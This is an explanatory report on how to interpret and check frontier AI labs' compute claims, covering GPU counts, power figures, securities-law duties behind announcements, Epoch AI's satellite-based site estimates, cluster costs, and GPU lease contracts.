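# Compute scaling claims by frontier AI labs: GPU cluster sizes, chip budgets, and how far stated targets can be trusted

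## What a compute claim states, and how outsiders check it

"Compute" is the AI industry's word for computing power, meaning the processors that train a model and later run it for users. The companies behind the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, regularly announce how much compute they have and how much they expect to have by a later date. Their figures run to hundreds of thousands of chips, gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars. These statements draw attention because better models have generally needed larger training runs (a training run is the single computation that produces a model). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months from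 2019 to 2025.

Outsiders have no complete register of AI chips. The best-known list of supercomputers, the Top500, relies on owners to submit their machines voluntarily. So anyone testing a claim starts with the company's own words and has to work out what the number measures before checking whether it is true.

### One site in four units

Companies state their compute in four units: chips, H100-equivalents, gigawatts, and dollars. AI chips are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, but Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Because these chips differ greatly in speed, analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip on sale since 2022. Gigawatts measure electrical capacity. A dollar figure may mean the cost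 of building and equipping a site or, in a cloud deal, what the tenant will pay over several years.

A campus in Abilene, Texas, shows how the four are related. It is the flagship of Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme of OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Crusoe, which built the campus, disclosed a figure of 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs for each of the eight buildings. Most of the other figures below come from *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), a page that the research group Epoch AI updates using satellite images and documents. The facility power comes from the group's *Methodology*.

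| | Building 1 | All eight buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 50,000 | 400,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 127,000 | 1,019,000 |
| IT power | 103 MW | 824 MW |
| Facility power | 147 MW | about 1,180 MW |
| Capital cost | $3.9 billion | $31.2 billion |

The rows can be calculated from one another. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), each GPU of this type has 2.53 times the rated speed of an H100, so 50,000 of them equal about 127,000 H100s. Each GPU's share of a server draws 1,833 watts. Other computing equipment adds 14%, bringing the total to roughly 2,090 watts per GPU. At that rate, 50,000 GPUs draw 104.5 megawatts, close to the 103 megawatts that Crusoe reported per building.

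The dollar row adds no independent evidence, because Epoch AI calculates it by multiplying IT power by a flat $38 billion per gigawatt. The rate also depends on which power is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. Removing the 14% overhead lowers the $44 billion to $38.6 billion, so that rate and the flat rate imply about the same cost for a given data center.

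A claim of "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000, because each Nvidia GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs. A GB200 NVL72 server, for example, holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, the speaker usually means GPUs. Quoted speeds can also be twice what most jobs can use, because Nvidia normally advertises operations per second "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the stated speed but that most jobs don't use. The H100's advertised 8-bit speed is 3,958 trillion operations per second, while its peak without sparsity is 1,979 trillion.

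Compute figures also depend on the number format, because chips calculate faster with 8-bit numbers than with the more precise 16-bit ones. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations because, to its knowledge, most frontier training runs now use them, while Pilz and colleagues counted 16-bit ones. They put xAI's Colossus, then the leading system with 200,000 chips, at 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, per second). At 8 bits the same machine reaches about 4 × 10²⁰. They extrapolated that the leading machine of 2030 will reach 2 × 10²² FLOP/s at 16 bits. Dividing that by the H100's 16-bit speed gives twenty million H100-equivalents, but mistakenly using its 8-bit speed gives ten million. Comparing chips in H100-equivalents avoids most of this problem if both chips speed up equally at 8 bits, but the unit still measures peak speed. Real jobs achieve only a fraction of the peak,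 which analysts call the utilisation.

Electricity figures are ambiguous unless they state what they include. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone, while facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses, so it is always larger. The developer Vantage is building another Stargate campus in Shackelford County, next to Abilene, and reports it as 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists the same campus at about 2 gigawatts of facility power, an estimate that allows for hot Texan summers and a closed-loop cooling system that uses less water but more electricity. Both figures are right, and the ratio of facility power to IT power is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness). Where Epoch AI lacks better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud owners, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else.

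A gigawatt also powers more compute each year. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of IT power runs about 690,000 H100s, or enough Blackwell chips to match 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI projects that the Shackelford County site, due in late 2028, will have 4.2 million H100-equivalents, or three million per gigawatt of IT power. The site has no chips yet, and the projection assumes that chip efficiency will keep improving at its past rate.

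Compute claims also differ in whose chips they count. A cluster is a set of chips at one site, networked so that they can work on one job, while a fleet is all the chips a company can use, across sites and owners. Abilene is one cluster in OpenAI's fleet, which also includes chips in the data centres of Microsoft and of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. At Abilene, Crusoe built the halls, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so all three can truthfully include the same 400,000 GPUs in an announcement, and adding up their figures would count those GPUs three times. Epoch AI notes that cloud partners own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Google and Meta, by contrast, own far more chips than their AI labs use, because advertising systems and, at Google, cloud customers take a large share.

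### From a wish to a training run

Whatever its unit, a number refers to some stage in the life of a project:

1. Wished for: an executive names a goal, with no site or supplier attached.
2. Announced: the company names a partner, a place or a date.
3. Contracted: a signed agreement promises the capacity, built or not.
4. Under construction: crews have cleared land or put up buildings.
5. Powered: a substation or power plant can supply the site.
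6. Operational: the chips are in place, with power and cooling, and able to run.
7. Used for one training run: a single job occupies the chips.

Projects shrink or stall between these stages. OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then moved that capacity to other locations, and Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. CoreWeave's contracted and active power are both public, and a headline could use either figure. CoreWeave reported 2.9 gigawatts of contracted power and about 590 megawatts of active power in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a ratio of nearly five to one. By mid-2026, the figures were 3.7 and 1.5 gigawatts, according to Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*.

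Power often arrives well before the computers. In January 2026, Abilene's one-gigawatt substation looked nearly complete in satellite images, but only two of the eight buildings were running. The word "delivered" can also refer to two stages that are months apart. Vantage promised to deliver the first Shackelford building in late 2026, meaning it would hand its tenant an empty building. When the Oracle executive Clay Magouyrk told investors in September 2026 that six of Abilene's eight buildings had been "delivered to the customer", Epoch AI took him to mean working chips, because Oracle owns the chips and does not run the building.

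Chips can also sit idle after purchase. Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running between half a quarter and two quarters after it is sold. CoreWeave once said installation took about three months and later said it took weeks, but in early 2025 overheating racks reportedly delayed many Blackwell systems for months after cloud companies received them. If a fleet doubles every year, a lag of one quarter means that about a sixth of the purchased chips are not yet running.

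The last stage matters most for the size of a model, and companies disclose it least. Meta, for example, built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, yet the largest training run it disclosed the next year used 32,000. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) cautions that its figures show how much power a site can draw, which may exceed what it does draw, and that several users or jobs may share one site. The stages can also differ widely at a single site. The ranking lists Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 megawatts of IT power in November 2026 and 1,925 megawatts planned for 2028.

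### What binds the speaker

A compute claim can put a lab under a duty to tell the truth and a duty to deliver, but a stronger duty to do one doesn't imply a stronger duty to do the other.

Social-media posts rank lowest on both counts. Elon Musk has posted several times on X about the Colossus sites, and Epoch AI uses his posts as evidence, but a post doesn't commit its author to building anything. A company blog or press release doesn't either, though it at least has the company's approval. On an earnings call, executives of a listed company speak to shareholders, who can sue over a deliberate falsehood, and analysts can press for details. Magouyrk's specific figure of 618 megawatts, 75% of the site, came from such a call.

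A letter of intent is less firm than it looks. NVIDIA (2025) announced one with OpenAI in September 2025, for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and an investment of up to $100 billion. In its next quarterly report to the securities regulator, quoted by Wccftech, Nvidia warned that there was "no assurance that we will enter into definitive agreements". In December its finance chief, Colette Kress, told an investor conference that the companies still had no definitive agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. In February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the $100 billion that "it was never a commitment", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Investment Wasn’t ‘a Commitment,’ Nvidia’s Huang Says* (2026). Nobody had misstated the letter's legal status, but readers of the headline figure could easily have missed it.

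A signed contract creates a duty to deliver, within its conditions. CoreWeave's $104 billion backlog in mid-2026 consisted of committed customer contracts, but the company counts that revenue on the condition that it can supply the capacity, so a late building delays the revenue.

A company files an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the public. The filing doesn't commit the company to building anything, but it carries the heaviest penalty for a false statement. Zecca (2026), in *Comments on Modernizing the Initial Public Offering Process*, a letter from the Nasdaq stock exchange to the SEC, describes American liability for misstatements as a mixture of strict, negligence-based and intent-based rules. The S-1 falls under the strict rules. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can recover from the company for a material untruth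 in the S-1 without proving any intent to deceive. Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Announces IPO Modernization Initiative* adds that this kind of filing exposes a company to stricter liability than a registration under the Exchange Act, the other main securities statute. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, stated in its S-1 that its Colossus sites had a combined capacity of about 1.0 gigawatt, and that figure therefore deserved more trust than a post about the same sites.

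Most compute claims concern the future, however, and American law is lenient with listed companies' forecasts. Since 1995 the U.S. Code has given forward-looking statements a "safe harbor" in private lawsuits. It covers projections of capital expenditure and management's plans and objectives, which include nearly every chip target. A company escapes liability if it labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. It also escapes if the statement was immaterial, or if the plaintiff cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. The provision creates no duty to update a forecast either, so it does not require a company that warned properly to disclose a missed target.

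The protection does not cover a first share sale, because the section excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering." A parallel section, the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, applies the same scheme to the Securities Act, which governs share offerings. Both sections protect only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, so they do not cover a private company's blog posts. They also do not cover statements of present fact, such as the number of GPUs running today, because these are not forward-looking. The SEC could lift the exclusion for initial offerings by rule, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, did ask in May for ideas on reforming what companies may say around an offering (Ervine, 2026, *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization*).

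Companies outside the safe harbor can still rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine in court. Under it, sufficient warnings alongside a forecast can defeat a claim that the forecast misled investors. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) notes that private companies can use it too, so they also have a strong reason to warn at length. Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 has 90 pages on risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). For someone checking a compute target, those pages are often more useful than the target itself, because the company must explain in them what could stop the chips from arriving.

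### How Epoch AI estimates a site

Readers can judge how careful a speaker had to be from the speaker's legal duties. Outsiders check whether the chips exist by looking at the buildings meant to house them. Epoch AI's database of AI data centres is the main public attempt to do this.

Epoch AI first finds sites through news reports, company announcements, social media and commercial databases. It finds some by accident, as when its researchers were looking for a Meta site in Ohio and came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites nearby. In satellite images, they distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of diesel backup generators, and a substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are too coarse to show this equipment, but they are frequent enough to show when land was cleared and roofs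 were closed. To see the equipment, Epoch AI buys images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer, which are sharp enough to count the fans on a cooling unit.

Outsiders can also check a data centre's air-quality permit, which it normally needs because backup generators pollute. The permit application states how many generators there will be and how large. Builders often size them to carry the site's full load, so their combined capacity is a guide to its peak power. This is less common at the very largest sites, so Epoch AI compares permits with other evidence. Company statements provide some of the information still missing.

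Heat then gives the estimate of power. Nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat, and the cooling equipment has to be large enough to remove it. From the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI worked out how a unit's capacity depends on its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. The calculation runs:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

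Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first line includes overhead because the cooling also removes heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversion.

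When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it prefers to calculate power by multiplying the number of chips by the server power per chip, as in the Abilene example, a method it considers more trustworthy. More often, it has to estimate the number of chips from the power. It infers the likely chip type from what the owner was buying one quarter earlier, divides the IT power by the power per chip including overheads, and converts the result to H100-equivalents.

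Epoch AI calculates that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. A site it puts at 1,000 megawatts therefore probably has between about 710 and 1,400. If a company claims a gigawatt and Epoch AI estimates 800 megawatts from cooling equipment alone, the difference does not disprove the claim. The factor of 1.4 is a safer guide to accuracy than the cooling model's record, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data used to check it. The model was almost exactly right in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity, and elsewhere its results fell between 77% and 118% of a reference value. Abilene is better documented than most sites. Six sources gave between 139 and 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

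The researchers made a larger error at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where they first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers. This led them to estimate one building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was implausibly high. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans, though one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

A finished exterior also does not show whether the chips inside are running, which makes it hard to date when a building starts operating. In its report of 17 April 2026, Epoch AI counted four buildings at Abilene as operational. Five days later Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational there, which is two buildings, and Epoch AI now dates the third and fourth to late May. Its current total for the site, a million H100-equivalents, is also partly inferred. Oracle has confirmed six buildings, and Epoch AI counts the last two as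 operational from 1 November because one of them looked in March the way Building 3 had looked seven months before it started up. Those two buildings account for a quarter of the total.

Outside databases also cover only part of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of operational AI compute worldwide on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. A year earlier, it covered 13 sites with about 15% of all chips delivered. The database covers the United States better than other countries and mostly leaves out sites below about 100 megawatts, which together can hold a substantial amount of compute. Pilz and colleagues, who relied more on public reports than on images, put their own coverage at only 10–20%. A site's absence from these datasets is therefore weak evidence that a company lacks the chips.

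### How Epoch AI infers a fleet

Even a perfect survey of data centers would not show who uses them, because cloud companies often keep their tenants secret. Epoch AI mostly estimates a lab's total compute from power, money or chip purchases.

OpenAI is the simplest case because it disclosed its total capacity, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that this figure refers to IT power, partly because the other reading would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over one million H100-equivalents. After allowing for rounding in the figure, it divides each year's added power among chip types in proportion to Nvidia's sales, adjusted for the delay between a chip's sale and its operation. If Nvidia had sold a million H100s drawing 1,500 watts each and a million older A100s drawing 1,000 watts each, H100s would account for 60% of the power sold, and Epoch AI would assign them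 60% of the new capacity. It then divides each chip type's power by the watts per chip to get the number of chips, and uses their relative speeds to convert the total to H100-equivalents. Repeating the calculation with many plausible values for each uncertain input yields a median of 1.74 million H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Outsiders can also estimate a lab's compute from its spending. Epoch AI estimates the lab's annual rate of spending on cloud computing at the end of the year and divides it by the price of running one H100-equivalent for a year. For Anthropic at the end of 2024, the calculation was $3.58 billion a year ÷ ($1.95 an hour × 8,760 hours), or about 209,000 H100-equivalents. The same method gives 1.64 million for OpenAI, based on its reported spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, which is close to the estimate based on power. The two estimates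 for OpenAI differ more for the end of 2024, at 506,000 from spending and 384,000 from power.

| Lab, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figure |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips, and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power figure from OpenAI |
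| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips, and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | Two known sites |

The width of each interval reflects the quality of the evidence. SpaceXAI's is narrow because nearly all its chips were at two sites whose details the company had published. Anthropic's depends on a memo in which OpenAI, a rival with an interest in looking larger, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Growth late in the year or cheaper chips could explain the mismatch, and Epoch AI does not claim to have resolved it. Cloud companies also use chips to serve the labs' models to their own customers, and whether to count those chips is debatable. The choice could move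 the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10–25%.

In compute estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, the least certain figure is each lab's share of its parent company's chips. Epoch AI starts from about five million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumes 69% were running, and assigns 46% of those to DeepMind. That share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%, and Epoch AI describes its equivalent for 2024 as "a fairly unprincipled guess". The estimated range for OpenAI's compute lies entirely within DeepMind's, so outsiders cannot say which of the two labs had more compute at the end of 2025.

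## What the chips cost, from 10,000 GPUs to a gigawatt site

The price of a cluster may cover only the chips, or it may also include the servers, the network and the building. Each server holds eight H100s along with ordinary processors, memory and power supplies. Switches and cables connect the servers, and the building provides power and cooling. The whole site costs roughly twice as much as the chips alone, so a price in a press report can mislead by that much if the report doesn't say what the price includes.

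### Prices per chip, server and rack

Chip makers rarely publish wholesale prices, and most public figures for bare chips are retail prices. IntuitionLabs, drawing on third-party guides, listed the H100 at about $25,000 to $31,000 in 2026 and the newer B200 at $30,000 to $50,000.

Better evidence exists for complete servers, though firm H100 prices from 2023 are hard to find. The nearest good figure is from June 2024, when Patel and Nishball (2024), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, put the servers for a 100,000-GPU cluster at more than $4 billion, or over $40,000 per GPU, in *100,000 H100 Clusters*. That October, Patel and Nishball (2024) advised small cloud companies on buying H100s in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*. They reduced a $270,000 quote for an eight-GPU server to $256,400, mainly with a cheaper processor, half the memory and simpler network cards. By August 2025 the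 largest cloud companies paid about $190,000 per server, after prices fell over the previous 18 months, according to Patel and Nishball (2025) in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*. Buyers in 2023 therefore probably paid closer to the 2024 prices than to the 2025 one.

Blackwell GPUs come mostly in racks of 72. The best public evidence on the price of the latest version, the GB300, is Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026), an investor newsletter's review of recent purchase orders. The newsletter altered the figures slightly to hide the buyer's identity.

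| Date | System and buyer | Price | Per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | H100 servers for 100,000 GPUs | over $4 billion | over $40,000 |
| October 2024 | H100 server, small cloud company | $270,000 | $33,750 |
| August 2025 | H100 server, large cloud company | $190,000 | $23,750 |
| August 2025 | The same with network and storage | $250,000 | $31,250 |
| August 2025 | GB200 rack, large cloud company | $3.1 million | $43,100 |
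| August 2025 | The same with network and storage | $3.9 million | $54,200 |
| August 2026 | GB300 rack, small order | just under $5.0 million | $69,000 |
| August 2026 | The same, installed | $5.7 million | $79,000 |

A large buyer in 2025 paid less per H100 for complete servers than the 2026 guides list for the chip alone. Retail chip prices are therefore a poor estimate of what AI labs and their cloud suppliers pay.

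GPUs account for about $3.4 million of the $5 million cost of a GB300 rack, or $47,000 per GPU. Most of the rest goes to ordinary processors, network chips and the trays that hold them. Power shelves, cooling plates, steel and cabling come to less than 8%.

A GB200 costs more than an H100 but less per unit of computing speed. With network and storage, it cost $54,200 in August 2025. It is rated at 2.53 H100-equivalents, so each equivalent cost $21,400, compared with $31,250 for an actual H100. The GB300 has about the same rated 8-bit speed as the GB200, yet the GB300 racks in Data Gravity's purchase orders cost 60% more than the GB200 racks of a year earlier. Order size explains some of the gap, since Data Gravity expects volume buyers to pay less.

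### Three clusters priced in full

These examples use the prices above and add two standard allowances. Pilz and colleagues put the network between servers at 19% of total hardware cost. Epoch AI allows $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $12 million per megawatt, for the building, land and utility connections. Pilz and colleagues cite a similar 2025 estimate of $11.7 million per megawatt from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield.

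A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 1,250 servers. At the October 2024 quote of $270,000 each, the servers cost $338 million, and the network brings the hardware total to $417 million. The cluster draws about 14 megawatts of IT power, so the building adds $167 million, for a total of $584 million. The chips alone would cost $250 to $310 million at retail prices. A company that rents data center space for its servers pays for the building through its rent, so its announcement might give only the $417 million for hardware.

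A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 12,500 servers. At the August 2025 price for large buyers, these cost $2.4 billion, or $3.1 billion with network and storage. A 139-megawatt site adds $1.7 billion, for a total of $4.8 billion. The June 2024 server price would raise the total to at least $5.7 billion, and to $6.6 billion if that price left out the network. Electricity would add little by comparison, since Patel and Nishball calculated that it would cost $124 million a year, about 3% of the servers' June 2024 price.

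A gigawatt of IT power can run about 439,000 current GPUs (GB300s), in 6,090 racks. SpaceX's S-1 gives 220 megawatts for a cluster of 110,000 GB300s, or 2,000 watts each, and other computing equipment adds 14%, bringing the figure to 2,280 watts per GPU. The racks cost $30.5 billion at the small-order price, installation adds $4.1 billion, and the site adds $12 billion, for a total of $46.6 billion before storage and the main network switches. A 15% discount on the hardware, the average that Pilz and colleagues assume for large purchasers, would lower the total to about $41 billion.

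| | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 GW of GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price date | October 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
| Servers or racks | $0.34 billion | $2.4 billion | $30.5 billion |
| Network, storage or installation | $0.08 billion | $0.7 billion | $4.1 billion |
| Building, land and utilities | $0.17 billion | $1.7 billion | $12.0 billion |
| Total | $0.58 billion | $4.8 billion | $46.6 billion |
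| Total per H100-equivalent | $58,000 | $48,000 | $42,000 |

The same calculation for GB200s at August 2025 prices gives $25.9 billion for hardware and $38 billion in total, or about $31,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's flat rate per gigawatt is also $38 billion, including $26 billion for hardware. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's related model of yearly running costs takes its server prices from SemiAnalysis.

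Other published figures for the cost of a gigawatt range from $35 billion to $60 billion. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reported a $35 billion estimate by the brokerage Bernstein, with $3.4 million of computing hardware and $2.5 million of physical infrastructure per GB200 rack. At $5.9 million per rack, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, or one for every 169 kilowatts. A GB200 rack and its share of other computing equipment draw only about 150 kilowatts, so Bernstein's gigawatt probably includes power for some cooling.

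Nvidia's own figure for a gigawatt site was $50 to $60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia was basing this on later chips, and Nvidia also gains if investors expect to spend more. The next generation, Vera Rubin, does cost more. According to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the chairman of Foxconn, which builds AI servers, said in June 2026 that a gigawatt of Vera Rubin would cost up to $47 billion. His estimate includes $32.4 billion for 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, leaving $14.6 billion for everything else.

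### Checking the method on Colossus

xAI's first Memphis site, Colossus 1, has two published prices that seem to conflict. Pilz and colleagues estimated $7 billion, while Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives $12.9 billion. Pilz and colleagues estimate hardware costs with this formula:

Hardware cost = chip price × number of chips × 1.64 × 1.23 × 0.85

The 1.64 factor converts the chip price to a server price, the 1.23 adds the network, and the 0.85 applies the discount for large buyers. Seven billion dollars for 200,000 chips is $35,000 each. Dividing that by the discount and network factors gives a server price of about $33,500 per GPU, close to the $33,750 that small cloud companies were quoting from in October 2024.

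Epoch AI's total includes the building and covers a larger machine, because xAI had added 30,000 B200s by July 2025, which raised the site to 340 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that in February 2025, when the site held the 200,000 chips that Pilz and colleagues counted, it was at 278 megawatts and had cost $10.5 billion. At $26 billion per gigawatt, hardware accounts for $7.2 billion of that cost, which is within 3% of Pilz and colleagues' estimate. The remaining $3.3 billion is for the building, land and utilities.

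This close agreement is partly luck. Pilz and colleagues expect the true hardware cost to be within a factor of three of their estimates in 90% of cases, which gives a range here of about $2.3 billion to $21 billion. Epoch AI's figure for building costs is also an average, whereas xAI moved into a former Electrolux factory and relied partly on gas turbines.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) gives a cost of $35.8 billion for the 946-megawatt second site, again at the flat rate. That is $32,000 per H100-equivalent, well below the $47,000 at Colossus 1, but only because the newer chips are faster per watt.

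SpaceX's accounts allow a rough check of Epoch AI's cost estimates for the two sites. *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the capital expenditure of SpaceX's AI business at $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, a total of $20.4 billion. Epoch AI's estimates rose by $21 to $26 billion over about the same period, depending on how many of the first 200,000 chips xAI had bought by the end of 2024. The estimates look about right, or slightly high. The comparison is inexact because leased equipment may not count as capital expenditure, while advance payments for later chips do.

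Press reports about xAI's Memphis sites have cited 555,000 GPUs for $18 billion, or about $32,400 per GPU. At the same prices, that would have covered an H100 with its share of the servers, network and storage in August 2025, but not a GB200's share of a rack.

The sites hold both generations of GPU. If 200,000 of the GPUs were the H100s and H200s of early 2025 and the rest were GB200s, the servers alone would cost about $20 billion at large-buyer prices. Network and storage would raise that to $25 billion, and a finished site of about one gigawatt would cost about $37 billion. Eighteen billion dollars could cover the bare chips or part of the order, but not the whole site, so dividing it by 555,000 GPUs would understate the cost of a working cluster by about half.

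### Who pays for the chips

A lab can use a cluster without paying for it up front, and a company that buys one spreads the cost over the years the equipment lasts. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost of owning a gigawatt of GB200s at $8.5 billion. In its model, each $1,000 of servers costs $240 a year, covering wear and the return that investors require, and each $1,000 of building costs $130. These rates come to $7.8 billion a year on $26 billion of hardware and $12 billion of construction, and electricity adds about $0.6 billion. The yearly cost is about $13 billion if the chips stay useful for three years and $7 billion if they last seven.

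Owning a chip is fairly cheap per hour. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* put a large cloud company's hourly cost in July 2026 at $1.17 for an H100 and $2.31 for a GB300. The cost per hour of use rises when the chip sits idle. Data Gravity calculates that a GB300 costs $2.56 per hour of use if it is busy 90% of the time and $3.84 if it is busy 60%.

Renting by the hour costs much more. In November 2026 the cloud provider Spheron charged $2.98 an hour for an H100 and $10.25 for a B200. At the H100 rate, 10,000 GPUs would cost $261 million a year, so the rent would exceed the $417 million price of the hardware in about 19 months. Customers who commit to longer terms pay well below the hourly rate and avoid the risk of owning chips that lose value when the next generation arrives.

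Suppliers and investors sometimes pay part of the cost. Patel and Nishball noted that Nvidia has invested in several of the young cloud companies that buy its GPUs. In its letter of intent with OpenAI, Nvidia planned to invest on a far larger scale. Some of the supplier's money returns as chip sales, so its investment and the customer's purchase can both be reported as new spending. Venture capital firms have also built clusters and rented them to start-ups at low rates in exchange for shares.

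### Google's lease of 110,000 GPUs

Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX, which owns xAI, for $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029. The contract gives a rental price to compare with the cost of buying a frontier-scale cluster. SpaceX disclosed the terms in a filing of 5 June 2026, which Cape Fear Advisors quoted, and Fortune (2026) reported the same price and number of chips.

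The rent is $8,360 per GPU per month, or $11.46 an hour. Epoch AI prices a cluster of nearly the same size, the first 110,000 GB200s at Colossus 2, at $9.1 billion including the building. If Google's GPUs are of that generation, ten months of rent would pay for the cluster, and 33 months would come to $30.4 billion, more than three times its price. The rent also covers electricity and staff, but these explain little of the difference, because owning and running such a cluster costs about $2 billion a year at Epoch AI's yearly rate, while Google's rent is $11 billion. Even if the chips lasted only three years, owning would cost about $3.1 billion a year.

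Google was paying to get chips quickly and to be able to end the contract early. It wanted the extra capacity for Gemini Enterprise, an AI product for businesses, according to Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*, and SpaceX promised the chips within four months. After 31 December 2026, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. The hourly price is close to Spheron's rate for B200s, which suits a contract that Google can leave almost as easily as an hourly rental.

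Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at the two Colossus sites, according to the S-1 passage quoted in Willison (2026). This contract, too, allows either side to leave on 90 days' notice. The rent comes to $5.27 per GPU-hour, less than half of Google's rate, but many of the chips are older H100s and H200s. If Anthropic has all of Colossus 1 and takes the rest from Colossus 2, it pays roughly $3.30 an hour per H100-equivalent. Google pays about $4.50 if its GPUs are Blackwells, so most of the gap in price per GPU-hour comes from the type of chip.

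The notice period also limits Google's commitment. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that Google must pay for at most six months, about $5.5 billion of the $30.4 billion in the headlines. Google owed nothing until SpaceX delivered the chips. If SpaceX missed the 30 September deadline by more than a month, Google could cancel, or take fewer chips and pay proportionally less. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, helped by computing leases. But that quarter ended on the day of the deadline, before Google's full rent began, so the revenue does not show whether the chips arrived on time.

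## The first claims of 10,000 GPUs and more, 2020 to 2023

In 2020, Microsoft ranked the first supercomputer it built for OpenAI among the five most powerful in the world. Google's lease from SpaceX covers eleven times as many GPUs as that machine had. Microsoft's announcement and three claims from 2023 are old enough to compare with what happened later.

### Microsoft's machine for OpenAI

In May 2020, at its yearly Build developer conference, Microsoft announced a computer system built with OpenAI and for OpenAI's exclusive use. The company described "a single system with more than 285,000 CPU cores, 10,000 GPUs" and a fast network link for every GPU server. It didn't disclose the type of GPU or the price. Microsoft was describing a system that already existed, rather than setting a target.

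*Microsoft supercomputers*, Lockwood's compilation of the company's public statements, lists the GPUs as V100s, the Nvidia chip two generations before the H100. Microsoft executives Mark Russinovich and Kevin Scott later dated the machine to 2019 and 2020 respectively, but both said it trained GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. Neither said how many of the 10,000 GPUs were used for the training. The number may have been well under 10,000, because Pilz and colleagues found that the largest company-owned machines of 2019 to 2025 had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed.

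Outsiders never confirmed the top-five ranking. Microsoft compared its machine with the Top500 list but did not submit a test result, and Lockwood marks the claim "not confirmed". The company did submit a result for a later machine, Eagle, which took third place in November 2023 with 14,400 H100s.

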